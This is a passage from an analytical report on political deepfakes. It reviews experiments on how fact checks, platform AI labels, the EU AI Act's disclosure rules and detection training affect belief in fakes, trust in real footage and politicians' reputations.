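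Someone who thinks Pelosi is lying may give both the video and Pelosi a low rating without suspecting a fake. The credibility scale in the von der Leyen experiment has a similar problem, because it averaged answers on whether the post was factually correct and whether it was authentic. A viewer who took the clip as real but thought the claim in it was wrong would have given it a low score. This could explain some of the gap between belief and opinion, but it does not explain why viewers' opinion of Pelosi and Buma did not recover after a fact check that made them less likely to think the footage was real.

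A video also seems to do harm that does not depend on whether viewers believe it. Americans who saw the Pelosi deepfake twice thought worse of her than those who saw it once, but they did not find it any more believable. Viewers may adjust their feelings about a politician as they watch. If they later learn that the video was fake, they can't tell how far their feelings moved, so they don't know how much to correct them.

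In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) called this kind of lasting damage a "belief echo." In three experiments, negative political information still affected people's attitudes after it was discredited, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson's results suggest that an echo can arise automatically or through deliberate thought. For example, a bad feeling might stay attached to a candidate's name, or people might reason that nobody would have made such an accusation against an honest candidate.

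In exploratory analyses of the von der Leyen experiment, Weikmann and colleagues found no sign that the fakes instilled a false belief about her views by way of their credibility. The loss of credibility and the false belief seem to have arisen independently. They also found that the deepfake, in which she welcomes refugees, hurt her ratings more among people with stronger anti-immigration attitudes, although these people did not find the video any more credible than others did. They seem to have rated her lower for an opinion they disliked, whether or not they thought she had expressed it.

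If a fake does harm both by being seen and by being believed, the same fact check can repair much of the damage in one case and little in another. Suppose a fake lowers a politician's rating by 0.3 points among everyone who sees it, and by a further point among those who believe it. If half the viewers believe a plausible fake, the average loss is 0.8 points. A fact check that persuades four in five believers cuts belief to 10 per cent and halves the loss to 0.4 points. If only 10 per cent believe an absurd fake, the average loss is 0.4 points. The same fact check cuts belief to 2 per cent and the loss to 0.32 points, a reduction of a fifth.

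These invented numbers illustrate how a fact check can correct people's belief in the scandal and still do little for the politician. Where Dan found that the fact check eliminated the damage, either the harm that did not depend on belief must have been close to zero, or the fact check must have won the politician some sympathy as the victim of a lie.

The fakes of 2026 are better than the 2021 videos, so more viewers will probably believe them. If so, they should do more damage, but a fact check should also be able to undo a larger share of that damage.

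### Explaining the disagreement

The two studies differ in at least four ways that could explain their results: how well known the politician was, how plausible the fake was, what the fact check said, and how the researchers measured opinion.

People may find it easier to clear an unknown politician, because they have no earlier feelings for the accusation to attach to. Other experiments with invented people do not support this as a full explanation:

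| Experiment | Person accused | Correction | Recovery of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Invented politician | Fact check | Most or all |
| Mickelberg and colleagues | Invented man | Retraction | Full in two of three experiments |
| Thorson | Invented candidates | Correction | Incomplete among people from the opposing party |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | Invented official | Warning before the video | About half to two thirds, on ratings of guilt |
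| *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* | Pelosi and Buma | Fact check after the video | None at first, then most within five days |

After fact checks, the reputations of invented people recovered fully in some experiments and only partly in others, so being unknown does not by itself explain how well a reputation recovers. Fame probably matters more for how much damage a fake does and how long the damage lasts. Many Americans already disliked Pelosi too much for a video to lower their opinion further, and those who liked her had years of other information on which to judge her.

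Plausibility is a better explanation. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, found that viewers considered a plausible deepfake of a prominent Democratic politician substantially more credible than implausible ones. But the implausible ones did more harm to the politician's standing. Absurd fakes therefore seem to do much of their harm without being believed, so correcting the belief would undo less of the damage. The Pelosi and Buma speeches contradicted what the public knew about the two politicians, while a sex or corruption scandal involving an unknown politician is more plausible because people have heard similar stories before.

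The Irish deepfakes fit this pattern. Their scenes were plausible, and once participants were told which story was fake, their beliefs and memories showed no lasting change. John Carter's confession fits less well, because a bribe is also plausible, yet much of the video's effect remained despite the warning. However, viewers read that warning before they heard the accusation.

The fact checks may also have needed to correct different things. When a fake accuses a politician of taking a bribe, showing that the accusation is false clears the politician. When a fake shows a politician making false claims in an outrageous speech, the politician is blamed for having said them. A point-by-point rebuttal of Buma's apparent claims about foreign influence would show that the speech was wrong, which most of his supporters already thought. To help Buma, the fact check would need to state clearly that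 he never gave the speech and give evidence of his actual views. It did make viewers more doubtful of the footage, so it presumably conveyed some of this. But if it mostly discussed the claims, it may have kept people's attention on them.

Differences in how the researchers measured opinion probably matter least. A correction should change answers to questions close to the accusation more than answers about general liking. The integrity scale in the von der Leyen experiment, for example, asked how fair, honest, friendly and corrupt she seemed. A viewer who learns that a bribery story is false has more reason to change the answer about corruption than the one about friendliness. Measurement could explain the disagreement if Dan had found repair only on questions like the one about corruption, but the videos also changed emotions and voting intentions, which are at least as far from the accusation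 as a general opinion of Pelosi.

The evidence best supports the content of the fake as the explanation, perhaps combined with a fact check that rebutted the speech's claims more than it cleared the speaker. It cannot separate the two, because the Pelosi and Buma videos were implausible and were also speeches. Researchers could separate them by making one plausible and one absurd fake of the same politician, and following each with either a rebuttal of the claims or a statement that the event never happened. Until then, fact-checkers lose little by first stating that the politician never said or did what the fake shows.

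Journalists who replay a whole fake video to debunk it may add to the damage if a second viewing harms the politician without making anyone believe the video more. Thorson raises a similar ethical concern about whether journalists should publicly correct false claims at all. Correcting a fake that millions have already seen still makes sense, but the concern is a good reason to describe the video or show a marked still instead of replaying it.

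### A week before the vote and the night before

Because the damage fades, a fake's effect on an election depends heavily on when people see it. If 80 per cent of the damage had gone by the end of the Pelosi and Buma study, which is one reading of "largely faded", and it shrank by the same proportion each day, it would halve about every two days. About a tenth of the damage would then remain on polling day if people saw the fake a week earlier, about two fifths if they saw it three days earlier, and about 85 per cent if they saw it the evening before.

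A fact check can prevent less damage when the fake comes early, because more of the damage fades by itself before the vote. Even a perfect fact check, shown to every viewer straight after the video, could prevent only the last tenth of the damage from a fake seen a week before the vote, but 85 per cent from one seen on the last evening. Speed therefore matters most at the end of a campaign.

Fact-checkers have the least chance of reaching people just before an election. Dan (2024) warned in a University of Innsbruck lecture, *Wahlkampf in Zeiten von KI* ("Campaigning in the age of AI"), that someone could release an incriminating fake shortly before a vote, too late to debunk it effectively. The fake audio of Michal Šimečka in Slovakia came close to this. According to *Deepfakes Vs Democracy*, published by the British research institute BISI, it appeared during the 48-hour ban on campaigning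 and press coverage before the vote, which made it very hard to debunk.

How much a fact check can help that night depends on the fake. If the fake shows a plausible bribe and viewers believe it, Dan's results suggest that a quick fact check could undo most of the harm among the people it reaches. If the fake shows an absurd speech, a fact check may convince people it is fake without restoring the politician's standing before they vote. In that case, removing the post would do more good than correcting it.

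The calculation for a fake released a week before election day is probably too optimistic, because participants in the study saw the video once or twice and heard no more about it. A fake that becomes a scandal stays in the news. Opponents and journalists repeat the accusation, and voters may see the clip many times, which could renew some of the damage. A week also doesn't give the effect time to fade for everyone who votes early or by post, since some will fill in their ballots on the day they see the fake.

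The surveys may also have exaggerated the fading. People who rate the same politician three times in a week may go back to their usual answer out of habit, and those who finish all three surveys may differ from those who drop out. The results do, however, count against an older worry, the sleeper effect, in which people at first dismiss a message from a source they don't trust but later forget why. Weikmann and colleagues suggest that it might apply to deepfakes. Here, it should have made the damage grow over the five days, but the damage shrank.

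The damage may also fade more slowly for little-known politicians. Pelosi and Buma were established figures, so voters could return to an earlier opinion of them. In experiments with mock social media posts about fictional candidates, corrected accusations still lowered the candidates' ratings up to two days later. The experiments did not follow people for longer, so they cannot show whether the damage would have gone by the fifth day. For a first-time local council candidate, a week may not be long enough for the damage to fade, since the fake may be the only thing voters remember about them.

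## Labels on AI-made images in social media posts

A fact check starts only after somebody notices a fake, and Lead Stories then took about three hours to check the picture of Clinton, Obama and Epstein. A platform can put an AI label on an image as soon as a user uploads it, because software only has to inspect the file, without anyone finding out whether the scene took place. A label added at upload appears every time the post is viewed, and only a warning issued before the fake exists could come sooner.

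Labels can be faster than corrections because they don't establish whether the event shown took place. A "Made with AI" label under a picture of a candidate in handcuffs does not tell viewers whether police arrested the candidate. Experiments suggest that labels slightly lower belief in fake images and also change how people judge the images around them.

### How a platform labels an image without checking the claim

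Many image generators record in the file's metadata that AI made the image. Some also add a cryptographically signed record in the C2PA format, or an invisible watermark such as Google's SynthID. Platforms check uploads for these signals and label anything made with their own AI tools. They also let users label their own posts, but someone who wants to deceive will not do so.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested whether platforms automatically label AI-made content. On 21 September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and posted them on four platforms. A day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube. Of the 23 unlabelled uploads, 18 carried a signal that free tools could read. TikTok and YouTube,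 for example, missed everything made with OpenAI's tools. The researchers checked only once, after 24 hours, so their test does not show how quickly the labels appeared.

Platforms label fakes already in circulation less often. The same team collected 10,722 posts with searches such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and classified 500 of them by hand. Only 33 per cent of the deepfakes they identified had a platform label, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. This may be partly because platforms strip most of the signals from a file when they process it, so a downloaded and reposted copy often carries none. SynthID and OpenAI's own watermark usually survived. Instagram and YouTube also put some labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away, where few people scrolling through a feed will see them.

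### Two kinds of label

Researchers distinguish process labels, such as "AI-generated", which describe how an image was made, from harm labels, such as "False" or "Misleading", which warn that it could mislead. A platform can apply a process label automatically, but it can't apply a harm label until a person or system has judged the claim.

The two kinds of label also cover different posts. A process label applies equally to a harmless AI illustration of a true story and an AI image of an arrest that never happened. It would not cover a cheapfake, such as a real photograph with a false caption, which may mislead just as many people. It also does little against openly synthetic attacks such as the singing Talarico advertisement.

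### Ten fake images in a Dutch experiment

In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (2025; published in *Digital Journalism* in 2026), Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues tested whether it matters who a label comes from. Weikmann also led the von der Leyen experiment. The researchers made 30 images with Grok, the AI tool on X, tried them on 100 people, dropped those that looked obviously fake or highly convincing, and kept ten. Five exaggerated the effects of climate change, including one of the Frisian Islands under water, and five illustrated false claims about immigration, including one of refugees pitching tents in a public park.

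In April 2025, 1,018 people in a representative Dutch sample each saw one of these images in a mock social media post for at least 12 seconds. The post had either no label or one of three labels, headed "Made with AI", "Flagged by independent fact-checkers" or "Readers added context", the phrase X uses for its Community Notes. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how accurate, authentic and believable the image was, and how strongly they agreed that the event had happened, for example that the Frisian Islands were under water.

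| Label | Credibility of the image | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI label | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-check label | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 |

Every label lowered ratings of credibility and belief, but the differences were not statistically significant. If labels had no effect, differences at least this large would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time for credibility and 14 per cent of the time for belief. Trust in AI or in fact-checkers did not make the matching label work better.

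All three labels in the experiment carried the same message under their headings, that AI had created the photo and that the claim in the post was misleading, so the experiment does not compare process labels with harm labels. Real AI labels usually include only the first part of that message. Any effect of the "Made with AI" label here is therefore probably larger than an automatic label would have on a platform.

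### Why the experiment could miss a small effect

About 255 people saw each version, and their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about two points on the belief scale. With that much variation and groups of that size, two averages have to differ by about 0.34 points for the gap to be significant. The gap was 0.23 for the AI label and 0.31 for the fact-check label. The community note's gap of 0.38 would have been significant in a direct comparison, but Weikmann and colleagues did not compare individual pairs of groups because the test across all four had found no significant difference.

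They had planned for at least 235 people per group, enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect they expected from an earlier American study of labels. The real effect was probably smaller. In a larger experiment described below, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. Comparing two groups of 255 people would give about a 33 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. An 80 per cent chance would require about 800 people per group.

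A rough calculation from the published averages, assuming the four groups were equally large, suggests that people who saw any label believed the claim 0.31 points less than those who saw none, and found the image 0.29 points less credible. Those gaps are about 0.16 and 0.17 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce gaps at least as large only about 3 and 2 per cent of the time, respectively. Choosing this comparison after seeing the data makes it less reliable, but the results look more like a small effect than no effect.

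Weikmann and colleagues also conclude that AI-made pictures are harder to refute than text. Their experiment had no text version, so they base this on earlier studies of text that used other claims and other people. Hameleers and van der Meer tested both formats and found that a fact check worked about equally well on text and pictures.

### Community notes on immigration

The effect of a community note varied by topic. Among the 516 people who saw an immigration image, belief in the claim averaged 3.31 without a label and 2.56 with a community note, a drop of 0.37 standard deviations that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither of the other labels differed significantly from no label. The image's credibility was also lower with the note (3.21 versus 3.75), but this difference fell just short of significance. For the climate images, the averages imply that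 belief was about 2.8 with or without a note.

The note lowered the images' credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration attitudes and people with little trust in fact-checkers. Garrett and Weeks found the opposite with health records, where a correction built into the post barely helped those who most wanted the falsehood to be true. One possible reason is that "Readers added context" suggests the note came from other users rather than an institution. Another is that people hostile to immigration believed the images more to begin with, so a correction had more to change. The second reason alone would not explain why the fact-check label, with the same message, had a smaller effect.

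I would treat the result as promising but tentative. The researchers split the sample by topic and tested three labels on two outcomes, which raises the odds of a false positive. They also hadn't predicted which topic would show an effect. Participants remembered the label's source least well for the note, which is odd if the source is what made it work. And the experiment showed the note from the start, whereas a real note appears on X only after users who usually disagree have rated it helpful.

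### Larger studies of label wording

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) had far more participants and found clear effects. In two experiments in late 2023, a total of 7,579 Americans each saw one post with a misleading AI-made image that had circulated online. The first experiment used 14 such posts and the second used 29. After an unrelated task to distract them, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

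On average, labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. In the first, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27, though only the difference between "Manipulated" and "AI-Generated" was significant. In the second, a label stating both that AI had generated the image and that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Neither message strengthened the other's effect, but the combined label lowered belief more than the "AI-Generated" label had in the first experiment.

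These results are compatible with the Dutch ones, even though the Dutch labels also combined both messages and so might have been expected to be closer to 0.34 than to 0.16. Dutch participants were already doubtful, with an average belief of 3.07 out of 7 before any label, so the labels had less belief to reduce. Some of the Dutch claims were also partly true. For instance, forest fires have happened in the Netherlands, and a reader who remembers one has some reason to keep believing part of the claim.

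Labels did less to limit spread. In both American experiments, people who saw a label were only slightly less likely to say they would share the post (by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations), and labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it. Platforms can apply these AI-only labels fastest, but they are also the least likely to slow a post's spread. Labels could do more if platforms also stopped recommending the labeled posts, but neither experiment tested that.

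### What labels do to other posts

Wittenberg and colleagues showed people only misleading AI images, so any increase in doubt counted as a success. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, also included true posts. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge news posts that paired a true or false claim with an AI-made or human-made image. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct AI labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong or missing.

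Labels raised the share of people who rejected a false claim with an AI image from 82.1 to 84.9 per cent. The second figure averages the two groups that saw labels, and correct labels worked better than faulty ones. But people who saw labels also believed fewer true claims with AI images and more false claims with human-made images. Their judgement of true claims with human-made images did not change.

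Overall discernment fell slightly, because people with labels accepted fewer true claims (41 per cent against 43) and just as many false ones (28 per cent in both cases). Höltervennhoff and colleagues call this overreliance, meaning that people treat an AI label as a sign that the claim is false and the lack of one as a sign that it is true. The loss is small and only just significant, and the experiment had equal numbers of all four types of post, unlike any real feed. Without labels, people accepted 28 per cent of all false claims but only 18 per cent of those with AI images, so they must have accepted about 38 per cent of those with human-made images. Labels therefore helped people reject false claims with AI images, which they already rejected more often, but made them more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

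A second experiment looked at fakes that the platform fails to label. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, mostly about politics. Six had real news photographs and six had AI-made or altered pictures that had circulated online. Some participants saw an "AI-generated" label on three of the six fakes, others saw a "Misleading" label on three, and a control group saw no labels. Everyone rated whether each event had taken place, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

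Both labels lowered the ratings of the fakes they appeared on by about 0.09, or 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations. This doesn't show whether wording matters, because the smaller text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI. When participants had seen labels on other images, their ratings of unlabeled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth the size of the direct effect.

More trust in real photographs is an improvement and would reduce the liar's dividend, while more trust in unlabelled fakes is harmful. Trust rose by 0.024 for real photographs, which was significant, and by 0.011 for fakes, which was not, but the study was too small to show whether the two gains differed. It also had no real photographs with false captions, the type of post on which labels did harm in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

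Labels have much less effect when a platform labels only some fakes. Suppose a label lowers a fake's rating by 0.091, and each unlabelled fake gains 0.019. If the platform labels every fake, the average rating falls by 0.091. If it labels 33 per cent, as in the audit, the average falls by only about 0.017, less than a fifth as much. Below about 17 per cent, labelling would do more harm than good. This calculation is pessimistic, since the gain for unlabelled fakes may be smaller than 0.019, and seeing fewer labels would probably make people trust unlabelled images less. Even so, finding more of the fakes would help more than rewording the label.

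Wrong labels are another drawback. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had flagged their own photographs. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups, some people accepted occasional errors, but one said of mislabelling, "if it even happens once then no trust". Mistakenly labelling a genuine photograph of a politician as AI also gives the politician an excuse to call it fake.

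### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers, the companies behind generative AI systems, to put a machine-readable mark in whatever their systems produce. Deployers, the people and organisations that use those systems, must visibly disclose that a deepfake is AI-made. The law defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

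The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how to read the definition of a deepfake. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, "existing" in that definition includes anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented voter stuffing a ballot box can count as a deepfake. Cropping a picture or correcting its colours does not make it a deepfake, but inserting a person can.

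An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed only part of this. It gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems already on the market before 2 August, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Newer systems had to comply at once. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the delay did not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and notes that nobody has to label content published before the rules began.

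The Act's duty to disclose exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which could cover many of the people who post fakes on social media. Anonymous forgers who are not exempt are unlikely to comply anyway. The Act also requires only a label saying that AI made the image, so a campaign could lawfully post a labeled fake image of an arrest without stating that the arrest never happened.

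The AI Act does not require platforms to label users' posts. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce risks to elections and public debate, and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do it. Guidelines from 2024 recommend that platforms use such labels during elections and keep them when users reshare a post.

The marking duty may therefore have less effect than it first appears. When Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test in September, providers of older systems still had more than two months to comply, yet 15 of the 17 files already carried a readable signal. The platforms labelled only 61 per cent of the uploads, mostly because they failed to act on existing marks.

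## Training people to expect deepfakes

Platforms leave many deepfakes unlabelled, but people who have learned how deepfakes work can apply that knowledge to any video on any site, before a fact-checker has seen it. However, the training may only teach them to distrust videos, including real ones.

### A warning or a game before a fake Biden or Trump

Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, tested two kinds of inoculation at the University of Iowa. A third of the participants read a text warning about the threat and typical features of deepfakes. Another third played an interactive game in which they tried to identify deepfakes, and the rest got no preparation. Everyone then watched a deepfake of either Joe Biden speaking for abortion rights or Donald Trump speaking against them, which either matched or opposed the viewer's own position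 on abortion.

Inoculated participants found the deepfakes less credible. They were also more aware of deepfakes, more willing to debunk them and more inclined to look for further information. The researchers had expected the game to work better than the text warning, because active training had worked better against extremist messages, but Zhang reports in *‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds* that both helped. This is useful for election offices, since a text warning is far cheaper to make and distribute than a game. Nobody yet knows how long the gains last.

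Viewers whose deepfake opposed their own position agreed more with the disinformation in it. In *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which introduces the journal issue containing the experiment, von Sikorski and Hameleers (2025) interpret this to mean that these viewers more readily believed a false picture of what their opponents stand for. On this reading, a supporter of abortion rights who watched the fake Trump would have accepted that the speech described Trump's position but would not have turned against abortion.

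This comparison is between two kinds of video, so it does not show that inoculation backfired. But as in the von der Leyen experiment, viewers may doubt the footage and still accept what it implies about the politician.

Participants in the Iowa experiment saw only deepfakes. The deepfakes' lower credibility could therefore mean that participants had become better at recognising fakes, or that they had come to doubt any political video. Kang and Valadez's meta-analysis found that media literacy made deepfakes less credible and people less willing to share them, but blanket suspicion would have the same effects. The growing scepticism towards visual fakes is likewise useful only if people still trust real footage.

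### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate skill from suspicion. In this theory, every picture gives a viewer some feeling of fakeness, and she calls it fake when the feeling passes a cut-off. The feeling is stronger on average for fakes than for real photographs, though some real photographs feel faker than some fakes. Training can improve her skill by moving the two averages further apart, or it can make her more suspicious by lowering her cut-off, so that she calls more pictures of both kinds fake.

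The calculation needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of fakes that people call fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of real pictures that they call fake. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, the measure of skill, is

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

and response bias, the position of the cut-off, is

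c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

A d' of zero means people do no better than guessing. A positive c means they lean towards calling pictures real, and a negative c means they lean towards calling them fake. Someone who calls every picture fake catches all the fakes but can't tell fake pictures from real ones.

Sensitivity can even fall below zero, meaning that people call real faces fake more often than AI-made ones and so do worse than chance. According to the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026), AI-made faces can look more authentic than photographs of real people, especially to older adults. A general warning to be suspicious would not fix such misjudgements.

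### Five short lessons in spotting fake pictures

Geissler and colleagues measured both rates by giving Americans one of five short lessons, or none, and then asking them to sort 15 pictures, ten fake and five real. The main study included 1,112 people after exclusions.

The text lesson described five kinds of error: impossible anatomy such as merged fingers, a glossy, too-perfect look, objects that could not work, physically impossible shadows or reflections, and scenes that make no cultural sense. The visual lesson added an example of each, such as a saucer floating beneath a cup. In the game, players had 30 seconds to click on the error in each picture and earned points for finding it. The feedback lesson gave no tips, but told people whether they were right after each of ten practice pictures. The last lesson was a paragraph on how image generators learn.

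Without a lesson, people caught 61.3 per cent of the fakes. The text lesson raised this to 68.8 per cent and the visual lesson to 74.3, while the other three made no reliable difference. The researchers then registered their predictions and repeated the experiment with 561 people. This time the text and visual lessons and the game all raised detection significantly. The d' and c values below are approximate because they are calculated from the second study's group averages.

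| Lesson | Fakes called fake (%) | Real pictures called fake (%) | Sensitivity (d') | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 16.7 | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Text | 79.8 | 22.3 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| Visual | 81.1 | 16.9 | 1.84 | 0.04 |
| Game | 77.7 | 25.2 | 1.43 | −0.05 |
| Feedback | 69.2 | 15.0 | 1.54 | 0.27 |
| How generators work | 71.8 | 19.8 | 1.43 | 0.14 |

Players of the game caught 9.2 percentage points more of the fakes than people without a lesson, but they also rejected 8.5 points more of the real pictures. Sensitivity (d') was 0.48 − (−0.97) = 1.45 for people without a lesson and 0.76 − (−0.67) = 1.43 for players, so the game taught no skill that this measure can detect. It moved the cut-off from a lean towards "real" to a very slight lean towards "fake". The visual lesson also removed most of the lean towards "real", but it raised sensitivity by 0.39. In the first study, the visual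 lesson raised d' by less, from 1.28 to 1.49, and the game again barely changed it (1.30).

The cost of a lower cut-off depends on how rare fakes are. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, set out the relevant formula. If a share *p* of pictures is fake, the chance that a picture someone calls fake really is fake equals

(hits × *p*) / (hits × *p* + false alarms × (1 − *p*)).

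At the rates in the table, a viewer with no lesson who sees a feed of 1,000 pictures, ten of them fake, would catch about seven fakes and wrongly doubt 165 real pictures. After the game, she would catch about eight fakes and doubt 249 real pictures, which is about 84 more real pictures doubted for one more fake caught. The chance that a picture she calls fake really is fake would fall from 4.0 to 3.0 per cent. After the visual lesson, she would also catch about eight fakes but doubt only 167 real pictures. Actual numbers would be lower, because people scrolling a feed are not looking for fakes and two thirds of the pictures in the experiment were fake.

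Geissler and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that their lessons, apart from the game in the second study, did not make people more sceptical of real pictures. They tested whether accuracy on real pictures stayed within five points of the untrained group's, and for every lesson in the first study the test was inconclusive, neither finding harm nor ruling it out. In that study, people who had the visual lesson accepted 80.0 per cent of real pictures, against 84.0 per cent without a lesson, while in the second there was almost no gap. Roughly pooling the two studies gives a loss of 2.6 points, with a plausible range from a slight gain to a loss of six. The possible loss is modest compared with the gain of about 13 points in fakes caught.

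The gains faded within two weeks. By then, no lesson had a significant effect in the first study. In the second, only the visual group still caught significantly more fakes (77.5 per cent against 68.9), and its lead in sensitivity had shrunk from 0.39 to about 0.16.

The training also had uneven effects on sharing. In the first study, untrained people said they would share 14.7 per cent of the fakes they had recognised, compared with 6.3 per cent after the visual lesson and 7.7 per cent after the game. Every group said they would share about 24 per cent of the fakes they took to be real. In the second study, no lesson significantly reduced sharing.

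### Warnings that spread doubt to real video

Earlier research had suggested that warning people about deepfakes could make them doubt real footage. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment by Ternovski and colleagues, who told people in general terms that advances in AI had made realistic fake videos possible. The warning increased disbelief in the clips that followed, whether fake or genuine. Warnings about false news had already increased disbelief in true headlines, and the generic warning in the Carter experiments later made viewers doubt the genuine confession. *Echoes of Doubt* calls this tendency to assume that online information is false "deception bias".

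Lewis and colleagues' experiment suggests that a warning may do little to help people who must find the fake themselves. They showed British participants five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Of those who saw only genuine clips, 34.1 per cent reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9 per cent of those who saw four genuine clips and a high-quality deepfake, so the fake went unnoticed.

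A third group watched the same mixture after being told that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Just 21.6 per cent selected the deepfake alone, and nearly half selected more than one video, though the phrase "at least one" invited multiple selections. Of the slightly more than half who selected a single video, about two in five must have chosen the right one, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing. The clips were harmless, so party loyalty could not have affected viewers' choices.

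Party loyalty can affect whether people believe political footage. WashU reports that in a study by Barari and colleagues, 81 per cent of Republicans but only 58 per cent of Democrats accepted a genuine clip of Trump urging caution over Covid-19 as real. The Democrats who rejected it were doubting a clip that flattered an opponent, not simply becoming more sceptical of every video. Training people to expect deepfakes could give such viewers another reason to dismiss footage they dislike.

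### Calling genuine footage a deepfake

In March 2022, during the invasion of Ukraine, people dismissed an authentic video of Vladimir Putin as a deepfake because of a glitch as his hand moved towards a microphone. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) tested the effects of such an accusation. Participants watched a genuine political video about the European Union's Green Deal, followed by an invented fact check. One version said the video contained misinformation and another said it was a deepfake. Some participants read the fact check straight after the video and others three days later, and 788 people completed the second round.

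Both accusations lowered the video's credibility, even when made after the three-day delay, and the effect of an immediate accusation was still present three days later. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder claim of misinformation. Neither accusation changed their views on the climate policies in the video.

A false correction therefore works much like a true one. It changes what people think of the footage more easily than what they think of the person shown, and it need not come quickly. A two-day delay did little harm to corrections of fakes, which is reassuring, but this tolerance for delay also lets a politician caught on camera wait a couple of days before falsely denying genuine footage.

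A separate question is whether the denial helps the politician. In early 2024, for *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed German participants real footage of one of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan or Robin Comey, slurring their words during a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a made-up response from the politician, either apologising or calling the video a deepfake. The analysis covered 182 people.

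Falsely calling the video a deepfake led to better ratings than apologizing. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, while Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. The claim also made people more inclined to think that the video was manipulated, but it did not lower their trust in the media.

But comparing the lie with an apology may overstate how much the lie helps the politician. An apology confirms the accusation, so part of the gap comes from the harm of confessing, and the study had no group in which the politician stayed silent. In Grohmann and colleagues' own analysis, the belief that the video was fake explained only about 0.20 points of the lie's 1.22-point advantage. Most of the rest may reflect the harm done by the apology.

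Schiff and colleagues, whose experiments the same paper summarises, did include politicians who said nothing. When people read about a scandal, politicians who blamed disinformation won more support than those who kept quiet or apologised. When people saw or heard it, claiming that nothing can be trusted these days earned no more support than silence, though there were some signs that accusing opponents of a smear helped. Half of the clips were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made denial harder. On present evidence, a politician who lies about a scandal caught on video does better than one who confesses, but may do no better than one who says nothing.

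None of these experiments trained people first and then had a politician deny genuine footage, so the link between training and the liar's dividend remains an inference. The table suggests how large the effect might be. People disbelieved a quarter of real pictures after playing the game, compared with a sixth without it. At those rates, a politician photographed in a real scandal would face 50% more doubters before denying anything.

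### Training that keeps trust in real footage

Researchers who favour inoculation answer that the distrust comes from poor training and that better training can avoid it. Their best evidence is *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes*, an experiment in which 297 people watched either a short video lesson or a control video. The lesson warned that deepfakes might manipulate them, then showed and debunked weakened examples. Participants then classified ten videos as real or deepfaked, and the inoculated group scored 0.625 standard deviations higher. The confidence interval, 0.61 to 1.32, fits a raw difference of about one more correct answer out of ten.

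This is a fairer test than showing people only fakes, because anyone who had merely grown suspicious would have scored worse on the genuine clips. Separate hit and false alarm rates would show whether people had become better at detecting fakes or only more suspicious. A Swiss study was less encouraging. Von Sikorski and Hameleers report that Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta found no direct effect of a short literacy lesson on people's ability to detect high-quality deepfakes. The lesson helped mainly those who already had experience with deepfakes or higher media literacy.

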